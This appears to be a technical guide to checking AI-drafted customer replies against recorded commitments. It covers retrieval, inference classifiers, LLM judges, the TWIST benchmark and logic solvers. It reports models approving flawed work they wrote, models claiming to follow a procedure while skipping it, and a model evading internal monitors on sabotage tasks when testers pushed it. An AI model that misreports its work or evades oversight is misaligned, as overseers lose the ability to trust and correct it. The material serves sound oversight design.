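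In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the code appeared as the model's own earlier work. Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect by itself. The bias came from the text's position in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had written it.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much the models could reason before rating and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. None of their tests involved a record of commitments, and a model may be less generous to its own draft when it has an explicit entry to compare it with. Still, a new conversation costs about the same as a follow-up question, so there is little reason to choose the follow-up. The bias also means that a builder who tests a self-check on prepared drafts from another source will probably get better scores than the check achieves on the model's own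 drafts.

### A different model

Models from different companies make overlapping errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models pick the better of two replies and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

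Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much independent information as 1.4 uncorrelated judges (3 / 2.12). This figure does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

In this study, large models from different companies were about as correlated as models from the same company, so switching companies did not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found higher correlations between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so a builder can't count on switching companies to make the check independent.

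Changing the model's size made more difference. The errors of large commercial models and small open-weight ones had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small model could supplement a strong checker, but it would let too much through as a replacement. If the system holds a draft whenever either checker flags it, it will also hold the drafts that the small model flags by mistake.

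A different kind of program may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges. The vendor of one decision model warns that it may read scope and negation literally. Language models explicitly instructed to heed both still repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors. Code that compares 43 with 40 doesn't make these errors, but it often needs a language model to extract the number from the draft first.

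### Whether the model carries out the check at all

All these comparisons assume that the model performs the check when told to. "Compare your draft with the record before you answer" is an instruction about procedure, and Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested whether models follow such instructions. In the main experiment, a user asked a model to open 50 files one by one, but the model also had a tool that could process them in a batch. Shin compared what the model wrote with the log of the tools it used. In the default condition, none of the six models opened the files individually in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 said in all ten of its sessions that it would follow the procedure, but used the batch tool each time.

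The zero result should be read with caution because Shin summarises the default prompt as "check these files", and it is not clear how plainly the prompt stated the procedure. When the prompt explicitly forbade batch reading, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time, but Llama 3.3 complied only 10% of the time and GPT-4o never did. The models are also old, and the paper is a single-author preprint.

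The differences between tasks are more useful for designing a check. When told to, models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions, but they masked personal data before analysing it in only 4%, even without a batch tool that might have led them to skip the step. Shin's explanation is that training rewards the text people see, which a written rationale improves and a masking step does not.

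Like the masking step, a silent comparison with the record can be skipped without making the reply look any worse. Builders who rely on self-checking should therefore require a written verdict for each commitment, including the entry's number and the relevant words from the draft. Even then, a model can write "C1: no conflict" without comparing anything.

Reading the final text did not expose the shortcuts. Nine people read the text of 29 sessions, and their majority vote recognised none of the 15 in which the model had followed the procedure. Six language models did better, averaging 40–53% correct in a three-way choice. A program that scored the tool logs was right at least 95% of the time. Shin also offers a proof that nobody can recover the missing information from text alone, but it assumes that this information is statistically independent of the text, which nearly assumes the conclusion.

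A separate call avoids much of the problem, because ordinary code makes the call and the model cannot skip it. The system can log the draft, the entries it sent to the checker, the verdict and the time. An auditor can then confirm that a comparison took place, but a careless checker would leave the same kind of log as a careful one. Occasionally giving the checker a draft with a known conflict helps to show whether it is careful, much as Shin planted errors in the files to see whether models had read them.

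### What written reasoning can show

When the check happens inside the model, the reasoning is the only trace it leaves. A passage that quotes C1 and states that 43 is more than 40 is some evidence that the model made the comparison, but the lack of such a passage is little evidence that it didn't. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers planted errors in the reasoning of models as they solved school mathematics problems. DeepSeek's R1 models reached the right final answer without correcting the error in their written reasoning in 55–78% of cases, and corrected it openly in under 6%. A small Qwen model was far more open about its corrections, so an auditor can't apply one rule to all models.

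The newest models may reveal less about their misbehaviour in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The accompanying system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, uses "monitorability" to mean the extent to which the reasoning contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without the company's internal monitors detecting them.

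Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide something, and OpenAI also reports that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. A model that forgets a price agreement when drafting a sales reply isn't hiding anything. The findings are still a reason not to treat the model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, as the only proof that a check took place. OpenAI concludes that auditing has to develop beyond the chain of thought. It has added separate monitoring to all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, which it says takes significant computing power.

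The reasoning could become even harder to use. According to Fortune (2026), safety researchers worry about reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more computation without writing it out. They mainly fear that other companies will copy the technique and extend it until people can no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

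### Checking before anything leaves the system

Chat services usually stream a reply, showing each word as the model produces it. If the manufacturer's assistant streams draft A, the customer reads "43 euros" before the checker has a complete draft to examine. The system can delete the sentence from the screen, but the customer may already have copied it.

A blocking check holds the whole reply until the checker has finished. If the model takes six seconds to write a reply and the checker takes two, the customer waits eight seconds for the first word, whereas a streamed reply would start almost at once. Each revision adds another round of writing and checking. Nobody notices such a delay in email, so a blocking check should be the default there.

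For chat, a builder can check the reply one sentence at a time and release each sentence once it passes. This catches draft A but can miss a breach that takes two sentences. Neither "We will ship all of November's orders together" nor "Our shipping date this month is the 30th" conflicts with the record alone, but together they break C2. The checker should at least read each new sentence along with those already sent, although in this case it could stop only the second sentence.

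A parallel check runs while the system is sending the reply. It adds no delay, but it can usually only interrupt the reply or prompt a correction. That may be enough for a wrong opening time, but it is a poor safeguard against a wrong price, since the customer may hold the manufacturer to whichever figure they prefer. Builders can save time and still block a bad reply before it is sent. The system can fetch the recorded commitments likely to apply while the model is still writing, and it can check several commitments in simultaneous calls and wait for all of them to finish.

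Tool calls need their own check. An assistant connected to the billing system might issue an invoice at 43 euros before writing a reply about it, so a check on the reply would come too late. The check has to run after the model proposes the call and before the system executes it. This is often easier than checking prose, because code can compare an invoice's product and price fields with C1.

### Connecting the checker and handling its failures

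The chip company Nvidia published an early design for such checks in *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), which describes an open-source toolkit that sits between the user and the model. Every reply passes through the toolkit, which can run a developer's own checks on it and substitute a standard message if one fails. One ready-made check asks a language model to answer yes or no on whether a piece of evidence entails the reply. This check was 80% accurate on a test with equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers. Rebedea and colleagues advised developers not to rely on the toolkit alone, especially for safety.

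Current products leave important choices to the developer. *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, the documentation for a logic-based checking service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), states that the service returns findings but does not block anything, so the developer's own code must determine whether to send the reply. A developer can attach the check to the model call or send text to the service separately. AWS recommends the separate call because it gives the developer full control over what the service checks and when.

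In the attached version, if the developer forgets to mark the text for checking, the service skips this check but still returns the model's reply without an error. The only sign is a usage counter that reads zero. A system that treats "no conflict reported" as "no conflict" would send every draft and appear to work normally.

The software around a checker needs at least three outcomes: compatible, conflicting and not checked. The last covers crashes, timeouts, unreadable verdicts and cases such as AWS's "too complex" result. The builder must decide whether to send an unchecked draft (failing open) or hold it (failing closed). Failing closed suits any draft that mentions a price or a delivery date, and any tool call that spends money. Failing open may be acceptable for a thank-you note, but only if something other than the failed checker has identified it as one.

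Holding a draft back can itself break a commitment if the manufacturer has promised to answer within one working day and the checker gets stuck, so someone has to be alerted while there is still time to reply by hand. The fallback message should not make a new promise that the failed system may not keep, such as "We will send you the price this afternoon." "We have received your question" is safer because it commits the manufacturer to nothing further.

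### Reminders as an alternative

The alternative that needs the least computation is to put the commitments in the prompt and hope the model keeps to them. This adds a few lines of input and almost no delay, and it can prevent bad drafts.

How well a reminder works depends partly on where it appears. In one of Shin's experiments, models followed the procedure 26% of the time when the instruction appeared only in a tool's description, and 65% when the prompt repeated it in several places. Wording explained about 36% of the variation in compliance, and position about 9%. Reminding a model after it had gone wrong worked best, with a single mid-session correction restoring the procedure in all 30 default-condition sessions. That result favours a check, because a lapse has to be detected before it can be corrected.

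Reminding a model of its commitments may work less well for promises than for procedures, at least when the model has a reason to break the promise. In Shi and colleagues' games, where models had such a reason, a reminder often failed. A reminder also leaves no verdict for an auditor, and when the record is long, the relevant entries still have to be selected, as they do for a check.

Most systems should probably use both a reminder and a checker, since a reminder reduces the number of drafts that need revising. If the reminder cuts breaches to 5% of drafts and the checker misses 20% of breaches in tests, the share of drafts that get through with a breach will probably be higher than the 1% found by multiplying those rates. The drafts that go wrong despite a reminder are likely to be the difficult ones, in which the model has misread what C1 covers, and a checker built on the same model may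 well misread it too.

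## Comparing a draft with the record by retrieval and language models

The usual procedure for comparing a draft with the record has five steps, whichever component does the checking. A program splits the draft into separate claims, finds the entries that might concern each claim, judges each claim against each of those entries, combines the judgements into one verdict, and names any entry the draft conflicts with.

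Draft A is a single sentence, but a model would more likely bury it in an email:

> Thank you for your patience. Your October order left the warehouse this morning. From 1 November the unit price is 43 euros. We look forward to hearing from you.

### Splitting the draft into claims

This email makes two claims that a record could contradict, one about the shipment and one about the price. A checker could compare the whole email with each entry, but the surrounding text can hide a contradiction. In *What Was Your Name Again?*, Lotfi, De Bruyn and colleagues (2022) gave a standard classifier the fact "My cats are called snow and winter." The classifier correctly labelled the reply "they are called snow and puffy" a contradiction. When the reply also included "I love them a lot", the classifier labelled it neutral. The polite sentences around the price of 43 euros could have the same effect.

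Each claim also has to make sense on its own. Lotfi and colleagues point out that an answer like "Nope" gives a classifier too little to judge. If the customer asks "Will the P-20 still cost 40 euros in November?" and the model drafts "No, 43", the program should first turn the answer into "The P-20's unit price in November is 43 euros", so it needs the customer's question as well as the draft.

Splitting can cause errors too. "If you release us from the agreement, the unit price will be 43 euros from November" is a proposal that the manufacturer may send, but a program that drops the condition turns it into draft A. Splitting also separates sentences that break a promise only when read together, such as the two about shipping all of November's orders on the 30th. It therefore helps to compare the whole draft with the record once, as well as each claim.

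### Finding the entries that might apply

Ordinary code can narrow the search by using the record's fields for the customer and the dates. If many entries remain, most systems rank them by embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a text in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

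cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. A system can compute the embeddings of all entries in advance, so for each claim it only has to compute one new embedding and pick the entries with the highest values. For the claim about 43 euros, C1 should be near the top.

*Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a memory system called MOSAIC. When MOSAIC saves a new item, it fetches the nearest stored items, and a language model then judges whether the new item contradicts any of them in its numbers, meaning or logic. A commitment check can apply the same steps to a draft.

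Similarity search works worst when a draft breaks a promise about a different subject. *STALE* (2026), a test of AI memory, includes pairs of statements in which news about one thing makes an older statement about another untrue. "Our warehouse is closed from 3 to 20 November" shares almost no words with C2, the promise to deliver within five working days, and an embedding may not connect them. If the search doesn't return C2, even a perfect judge will miss the conflict. A builder can reduce this risk by always giving the judge the few entries on price, delivery and payment.

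### Why similarity is a poor verdict

A draft can be very similar to the promise and still contradict it, so the judging step is necessary. Draft A shares "unit price" and "euros" with the sales manager's original sentence, and draft B shares "40 euros" and "unit". Both would probably score fairly high because both are about the P-20's price, even though one breaks the promise and the other confirms it.

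*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audits a deployed program that used similarity in this way. The program checked whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same as the original and raised an alarm if the cosine similarity fell below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them, which turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug", scored 0.9608. The 56 altered rewrites scored between 0.832 and 0.9997 and the 15 faithful ones between 0.869 and 0.993, so moving the threshold would hardly have helped. Among the changes the program handled worst were changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", which a commitment check has to catch.

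Changing one word can reverse an instruction, whereas a faithful restatement may replace nearly every word. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence had a similarity of 0.98 to its negation, but 0.96 to a version with the words "very well" added.

Embeddings carry some information about meaning. *Sentence Smith* (2025) found that negation misled embedding models in about 29% of the cases that used it. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine set-ups separated them with scores of 0.79 to 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But installing a better embedding model did not fix the program's failures on newly written examples. Frias's collections are small, and the audit of harmful rewrites covers a single deployed program, but the mechanism is general enough that a builder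 should use similarity only to find entries.

### Judging a pair with an inference classifier

The oldest method for judging a pair is natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral. An NLI classifier is usually a small model trained on many labelled pairs. It takes a premise (here, the entry) and a hypothesis (the claim from the draft) and returns a probability for each relation.

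For draft A, the premise is "The P-20's unit price is 40 euros until 31 December" and the hypothesis is "The P-20's unit price is 43 euros from 1 November." The correct answer is contradiction. The classifier has to detect both that the prices are incompatible and that the periods overlap. If the start date in the draft were 1 January, the correct answer would be neutral, though the wording would be almost identical. For draft B, the correct answer is entailment, provided that "the rest of the year" refers to the year of the promise. A classifier that doesn't receive the draft's date might return neutral, but the commitment check would let the draft through either way.

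*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to chatbots. Its training set of about 310,000 pairs came from conversations in which each speaker had a short list of personal facts. Annotators had reduced many of the sentences to triples such as "I, have pet, dog". Sentences with the same triple counted as entailing each other, and changing the relation, the object or a number produced contradictions, such as "I have three sisters" and "I have four sisters". A classifier trained on these pairs labelled 86% of new pairs correctly, while the same design trained on image captions labelled only 46% correctly. A general-purpose classifier may therefore do poorly on business letters and would need to be tested on them first.

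Welleck and colleagues then used their best classifier to lower the ranking of candidate replies that contradicted the chatbot's personal facts. Human judges marked 16% of replies as contradictory, down from 25%, but the margins of error overlap because each version of the chatbot had only 100 conversations. The method also assumes that any contradiction can be found in just two sentences, which is untrue of the November shipping plan.

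In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) extended contradiction detection from single sentences to conversations. Their dataset, DECODE, contains 17,713 conversations in which a person deliberately wrote a last message that contradicts an earlier one. They compared two ways of using a classifier. One gave it the whole conversation as a single text. The other paired the last message with each earlier message by the same speaker and kept the highest contradiction score.

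The whole-conversation version was slightly more accurate than the pairwise version on conversations like those it had trained on (97% compared with 93%), but much less accurate on real chats between people and bots (70% compared with 85%). When Nie and colleagues deleted the earlier messages that made the last one a contradiction, the whole-conversation version still reported a contradiction in about two thirds of cases, apparently because it had learned what contradictory messages tend to sound like.

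Those tests contained equal numbers of contradictory and compatible messages. The unedited chats contained 8,933 messages from people and bots, but only 381 were contradictory. The pairwise classifier caught 74% of the contradictory messages, but only 24% of the messages it flagged were contradictory.

Nie and colleagues also used the classifier to choose among 40 candidate replies. Contradictions fell from 29% to 1% as measured by the classifier, but only from 32% to 26% as judged by humans. Choosing replies by a checker's score partly selects for the checker's mistakes, so a builder needs another measure to find out whether the replies have improved.

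By 2024, researchers were training larger models for the same task. *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* (Wen, Li and colleagues, EMNLP 2024) presented about 12,400 short conversations, half of them contradictory. Without extra training, five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters correctly judged whether a conversation was contradictory 34% to 64% of the time. Training raised the accuracy of four of them to between 95% and 97%. Before training, at most 43% of any model's explanations of the contradictions passed an automatic quality test, and afterwards 80% to 87% did.

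After these models rewrote the test conversations, a trained detector flagged between 4% and 10% of them as contradictory, down from 49%. Giving the models an explanation of the contradiction helped. The detection results probably overstate how well the method works. ChatGPT wrote the contradictory conversations, but the compatible ones came from two older collections, so a model could do well partly by recognising ChatGPT's style. The conversations are also short, averaging four sentences.

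Shil and Samui argue that classifiers struggle when two claims differ only in a number, because the many shared words outweigh the difference, and when the earlier claim is far back in a long conversation. They did not measure either effect. Frias tested an inference classifier as a replacement for the similarity check. It scored 0.83 on one collection of rewritten instructions and 0.53, close to guessing, on a collection from a separate writing session.

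### Judging with a large language model

An LLM judge is a large language model with written instructions for the comparison. It can read an entry with its scope, dates and status, the whole draft and the messages around it, none of which fit easily into a pair of sentences. The instructions have to define a conflict, because the everyday sense of the word is too broad. Panda (2026), in *TWIST*, used a model to screen test material and told it that asking about a change, or acknowledging one, is not a contradiction. The model was also not to excuse a conflict by imagining later changes that nobody had recorded. Instructions for the manufacturer might adapt these rules as follows:

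> For each commitment below, answer "conflict", "no conflict" or "cannot tell". Answer "conflict" if sending the draft, or doing what it announces, would break the commitment as recorded. Asking for a change, acknowledging a recorded change or mentioning the same subject is not a conflict. Do not assume changes that the record does not show. For each conflict, give the commitment's number, the exact words in the draft that conflict with it and a one-sentence reason.

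For draft A, the judge should return "conflict", C1, the words "the unit price is 43 euros" and a reason such as "C1 fixes the price at 40 euros until 31 December." For draft B, it should return "no conflict". Draft D requests a release, so the rule about asking for a change keeps it from being flagged as a conflict.

The table compares what each method should do with the two drafts. These are expected results, not measurements.

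| | Embedding similarity | Inference classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives | two texts, each converted separately | one entry and one claim | instructions, full entries, the draft and nearby messages |
| Returns | one number | a probability for each of three relations | a verdict for each entry, with quoted words and a reason |
| Draft A and C1 | fairly high | contradiction, if it handles the price and dates correctly | conflict |
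| Draft B and C1 | fairly high | entailment or neutral | no conflict |
| Best use | finding entries | a fast first judgement | the final judgement |

### Combining the verdicts and citing the entry

The simplest way to combine the judgements is to hold the draft if any pair conflicts. For a classifier that returns probabilities, this means taking the highest one, as Nie and colleagues did:

score(draft) = max p(claim i contradicts entry j), over all pairs i, j

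The system holds the draft if any pair of claim and entry scores above a threshold. This rule suits a task in which one broken promise makes a reply wrong, but a false alarm becomes more likely as the number of pairs grows. Five claims and ten entries make 50 pairs. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of compatible pairs, and these errors were independent, the system would hold about 40% of compatible drafts of this size. It therefore makes sense to have an LLM judge check the pairs the classifier flags, or to let the judge read all the likely entries in one call.

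The model that revises the draft needs the verdict to include the entry's number and the words quoted from the draft, and so does an employee who has to decide whether the checker is right. Ordinary code can also check that the entry is in the record and that the quoted words are in the draft. If either is missing, the system should treat the draft as unchecked. A correct alarm can still come with the wrong evidence. On DECODE's main test, the pairwise classifier gave the right verdict 93% of the time, but it both gave the right verdict and identified exactly the right earlier messages only 81% of the time.

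### A direct test of draft checking

Most of these experiments use conversations of a few sentences, where finding the relevant messages is hardly a problem. Panda's TWIST, a proposed set of four tests for AI memory systems, comes much closer to the task. Its tracks cover noticing unprompted that a speaker has changed position (Track A), checking drafts before they are sent (Track B), answering with current instead of outdated facts (Track C), and withholding sensitive information (Track D). So far only Track B has data and results. Panda released a preliminary version in July 2026 and reported results on the human-validated version, described here, in September.

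In Track B, a system takes in a long conversation and then receives a draft message to one of the speakers. It decides whether the draft contradicts the conversation and cites the messages that the draft contradicts. The ten conversations come from LoCoMo, a collection of chats between invented characters, and have 369 to 689 turns each. Of the 161 drafts in the final test, 38 contradict the conversation, 61 plainly agree with it, and 62 are hard negatives, which look like contradictions but are compatible with it.

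One contradicting draft wishes someone luck in a marathon after she has injured her knee. Another assumes that a person has given up an adoption plan she is still pursuing, and a third asks how a banking project is going after the recipient has lost his job at the bank. The hard negatives include praise for someone who is "still committed" to a plan, references to a break that the person did take, and questions about whether something has changed. Draft D is similar to these.

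The examples in Track B also differ from a commitment check because none of the contradictions concerns a promise the sender made. Each is with something the recipient said, because Panda required this of the evidence. The test measures whether a system can find and compare the right messages in a long history, but not whether it understands debts, conditions or releases.

#### How Panda built and filtered the drafts

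GPT-4o generated about 490 drafts, and 200 passed automatic screening. Code first rejected a draft if the message numbers were invalid, if someone other than the recipient had written the cited messages, or if a contradicting draft came without a word-for-word quotation from those messages. A language model then read only the cited messages and their dates, and checked that they stated the relevant fact and that the draft contradicted it.

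Three faults accounted for most of the rejections. Some drafts attributed a statement to the wrong person. Others were meant to contradict the record but only mentioned something missing from it, such as a podcast nobody had discussed. A third group only asked whether the recipient had changed their mind, which does not contradict the record. Anyone who uses a model to write test drafts for a commitment check should look for these faults.

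Two people, one of them Panda, then labelled the 200 drafts without seeing the intended answers. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.565, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both labels matched the intended answer for almost all the compatible drafts but for only 36 of the 74 contradicting ones. They independently marked 31 drafts as depending on evidence that was unclear on its own. Of these, 26 came from extra rounds of generation that Panda had run to get more contradictions.

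After discussion, Panda removed 39 drafts, 36 of them contradicting, and agreement on the remaining 161 was 0.851. Panda acknowledges that the higher figure largely reflects the removal of disputed cases. The removal also left mostly clear contradictions in the final test, so recall may be lower on real correspondence, where nobody removes the unclear cases.

#### Results

Panda tested GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model in four set-ups each, giving them the draft alone, with messages found by a search, with the full transcript, or with only the messages that human labellers had confirmed as evidence. The thirteenth set-up was MindTwin, a commercial product that runs on GPT-4o. In the table, recall is the share of contradicting drafts that the system flagged, and the two specificity columns give the share of compatible drafts that it let through. The last column counts a contradicting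 draft only if the system flagged it and included a correct message in its first three citations.

| Material | Model | Recall | Specificity, plain drafts | Specificity, hard negatives | Flagged with correct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Draft only | Claude | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Draft only | Gemini | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
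| Retrieved messages | GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Retrieved messages | Claude | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Retrieved messages | Gemini | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Full transcript | GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Full transcript | Claude | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Full transcript | Gemini | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Confirmed evidence | GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
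| Confirmed evidence | Claude | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Confirmed evidence | Gemini | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| MindTwin product | GPT-4o | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

Given the right evidence, all three models caught every contradiction. The screening partly guaranteed this, since Panda kept only drafts whose contradiction was clear from the cited messages alone. The result still suggests that recognizing a clear contradiction is not the main difficulty.

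The same condition produced many false alarms. Claude let through only half of the hard negatives when it saw a few isolated messages, but 92% when it had the full transcript. Praise for someone's continued commitment can look wrong next to a single complaint about the plan, but harmless in the context of the whole conversation. GPT-4o, however, flagged more than half of the hard negatives with the confirmed evidence and even more with the full transcript, so missing context is not the only cause of its over-flagging.

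Retrieval caught 76% to 97% of contradictions, depending on the model, but also wrongly flagged 16% to 43% of hard negatives. Claude flagged 92% of the contradicting drafts but cited a correct message for only 50%. In a commitment check, the model would then revise the other flagged drafts based on the wrong entry.

Claude, when given the full transcript, came closest to solving the task. Its recall was 0.95 (95% interval 0.83 to 0.99, 38 drafts) and its hard-negative specificity was 0.92 (95% interval 0.83 to 0.97, 62 drafts).

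MindTwin almost never raised a false alarm but caught only 42% of contradictions. Across three runs on the same conversations, its recall was 42% twice and 32% once. Before the test, Panda predicted that systems with special mechanisms for handling contradictions would score differently from plain retrieval. MindTwin had higher specificity, but plain retrieval had much higher recall.

Conversation length seemed to matter too. In conversations of 620 turns or more, MindTwin's recall was 31%, compared with 48% in shorter ones, and Gemini's recall with retrieval was 62%, compared with 84%. Claude's recall with the full transcript did not fall. Only 13 contradicting drafts came from the longer conversations, so this is weak evidence at most.

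#### Clues in the wording of the drafts

GPT-4o flagged 71% of the contradicting drafts without seeing any conversation, so the drafts themselves must contain clues. A word-counting classifier also did better than chance, with an accuracy of 65% when both classes count equally. Words such as "heard" and "decided" were more common in contradicting drafts, presumably because these often begin by assuming some piece of news. GPT-4o wrote the drafts, which may help explain why it flagged the contradicting ones much more often than Claude and Gemini did.

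This leakage makes GPT-4o's results hard to interpret. Its recall of 0.97 with retrieved messages is well above 0.71, but it may still have caught some of those contradictions more from the draft's style than from the evidence. Gemini's results are easier to interpret because it flagged almost nothing without a record. MindTwin runs on GPT-4o but caught fewer contradictions than GPT-4o did with no record. Panda plans to add compatible drafts in the same suspicious style to a later version.

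#### The author's commercial interest

Panda works for MindTwin, which funded and built the test and sells the product in the table. Panda also labelled the drafts and led the discussion about which to remove. The emphasis on hard negatives favours the product, since specificity is its strength. However, the published results show that the product missed more than half of the contradictions, and Panda has released the drafts, the rejected items, the labels and every system's answers, so others can check them. No outside group had reported results on the test when Panda released this draft of the paper. The comparison between full transcripts and retrieval is probably more trustworthy than the rest, because it does not depend on the product.

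### Retrieving entries or supplying the whole record

The TWIST results favour giving the judge as much of the record as it can use, which is often easy for commitments. If a full entry like C1 takes about 200 tokens, 150 entries for one customer take about 30,000, which current models can read in a single call. Supplying every entry removes the risk that a search misses C2 when the draft mentions only a warehouse closure. Checking each draft this way costs more, though many providers charge less for text that stays the same between calls.

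Each entry should include the source message, the replies around it and the history of any changes, which should help the judge recognise an agreed exception. A record of one-line promises resembles the isolated messages that led Claude to flag half of the hard negatives. Panda tested transcripts, not compiled records, so a builder would have to confirm that a well-kept record works as well or better.

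Giving a model more text does not always help. GPT-4o's hard-negative specificity fell from 0.57 with retrieved messages to 0.37 with the full transcript. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave more like Claude did here, but it takes little effort to run the same drafts both ways with the model that will do the checking.

When the record is too long for one call, the search should return more entries than seem necessary, because the judge can ignore irrelevant entries but won't see any that the search missed. The judge can also read the record in parts. *M³Exam* (2026) includes a prompt for checking long generated conversations this way. After a model has examined each part separately, it receives an overview with a summary line for each exchange and looks only for contradictions between distant parts. However, a summary can omit the detail needed to find a contradiction. "The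 two sides discussed P-20 prices" would not help anyone catch draft A, so an overview of a commitment record should keep every amount, date and condition.

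## Comparing a draft with the record by rules and logic solvers

An LLM judge's verdict on the same draft may change between models or between runs. Ordinary code is more predictable. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) reports tests in which six language-model checkers let through between 2% and 48% of unauthorised requests, while the verdicts of a check written in code did not depend on the model.

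### Which commitments can become rules

C1 specifies a product, an amount and a period, so a rule can check it. Rules can usually check delivery deadlines, spending limits and permissions too. A rule can also compare two facts without any fixed number. *interwhen* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checking code. In its example, a shop may refund a cancelled order only to the original payment source, and the code tests whether the refund target and the payment source are the same. Instructions such as "respond as soon as possible" are much harder to check reliably.

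| Commitment | Possible rule | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unit price of 40 euros until 31 December | price = 40 for every order date in the period | the rule may ignore surcharges |
| Delivery within five working days | delivery date no later than the deadline | the code needs a calendar and an agreed starting point |
| Contact by email only | channel = email | an automatic text message may or may not count as contact |
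| "Reasonable effort" to deliver before Christmas | none | the answer depends on the circumstances |
| Negotiating in good faith | none | the answer depends on intentions |
| A friendly tone | none | readers differ |

AWS likewise warns that logic-based checking needs precise rules and does not suit subjective decisions. A builder can sometimes make a vague promise checkable by asking the customer to agree on a number, such as "within one working day" instead of "as soon as possible". If the builder picks the number without the customer's agreement, the check will enforce a promise that nobody made. Commitments that stay vague are better left to an LLM judge or a person.

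Even a precise rule may be unsuitable for blocking a draft. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) lets code block an AI agent's work only if the code can observe its inputs, applies a deterministic criterion linked to a source, and gives the same result in the same circumstances. C2 is precise, but code cannot check the draft "Your goods arrived on Tuesday, within the five days" against it without the carrier's delivery data.

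### How a solver finds a conflict

An ordinary comparison is enough to check a single price. A solver becomes useful when several entries and facts have to be consistent with each other. A set of statements is satisfiable if some choice of values makes all of them true at once. SAT solvers are programs that search for such values when every unknown is either true or false. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, such as Z3, also handle numbers and other kinds of data, so they suit prices and dates.

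For orders of the P-20, C1 becomes:

price(d) = 40, for every order date d from 12 March to 31 December

Draft A adds:

price(1 Nov) = 43

Since 1 November falls within the period, C1 requires the price on that day to be 40. The price can't be both 40 and 43, so the solver reports that the statements are unsatisfiable. It can also return an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the statements that cannot all be true together. Here the core consists of C1 and the draft's claim, even if the record has 150 other entries, so the system can show the model which entry the draft conflicts with. A core isn't always the smallest possible subset, so it may include an entry that has nothing to do with the conflict.

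Draft C adds a different statement:

surcharge(1 Nov) = 3

The solver can set the price to 40 and the surcharge to 3, so the draft passes. The full entry for C1 covers all charges per unit except tax and freight, but this helps only if the formula includes it:

price(d) + surcharge(d) = 40, for the same dates

With both lines in the record, draft C fails because 40 plus 3 is not 40. The second line alone would not make it fail, because the solver could satisfy that line by setting the price to 37.

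The same solver can distinguish the three relations between a draft and the record. Let R stand for the record and D for the draft's claims:

- R ∧ D is unsatisfiable: the draft contradicts the record.
- R ∧ ¬D is unsatisfiable: the record entails the draft.
- Both are satisfiable: the draft is neutral.

C1 entails Draft B, and a price of 43 euros from 1 January is neutral. A commitment check needs only the first test.

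The plan to ship all of November's orders together on the 30th shows the advantage over a simple comparison. The solver receives four statements:

- C2: each order arrives within five working days of the order date.
- The draft: every November order ships on 30 November.
- A general fact: no order arrives before it ships.
- The order book: the customer placed an order on 3 November.

No two of these statements conflict, but the four cannot all be true. If the builder leaves out the order book, the solver finds no conflict, because the customer might place all its November orders in the last few days of the month.

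The record must also be consistent on its own. Suppose the new price of 39 euros in C4 starts on 1 December, but the formula for C1 still applies through 31 December. The solver will then report a conflict for every draft, even "Your order left the warehouse this morning", because no values satisfy the record. A builder should run the solver on the record alone after each change, and in this case should end C1's formula on 30 November.

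### What the proof leaves to the translation

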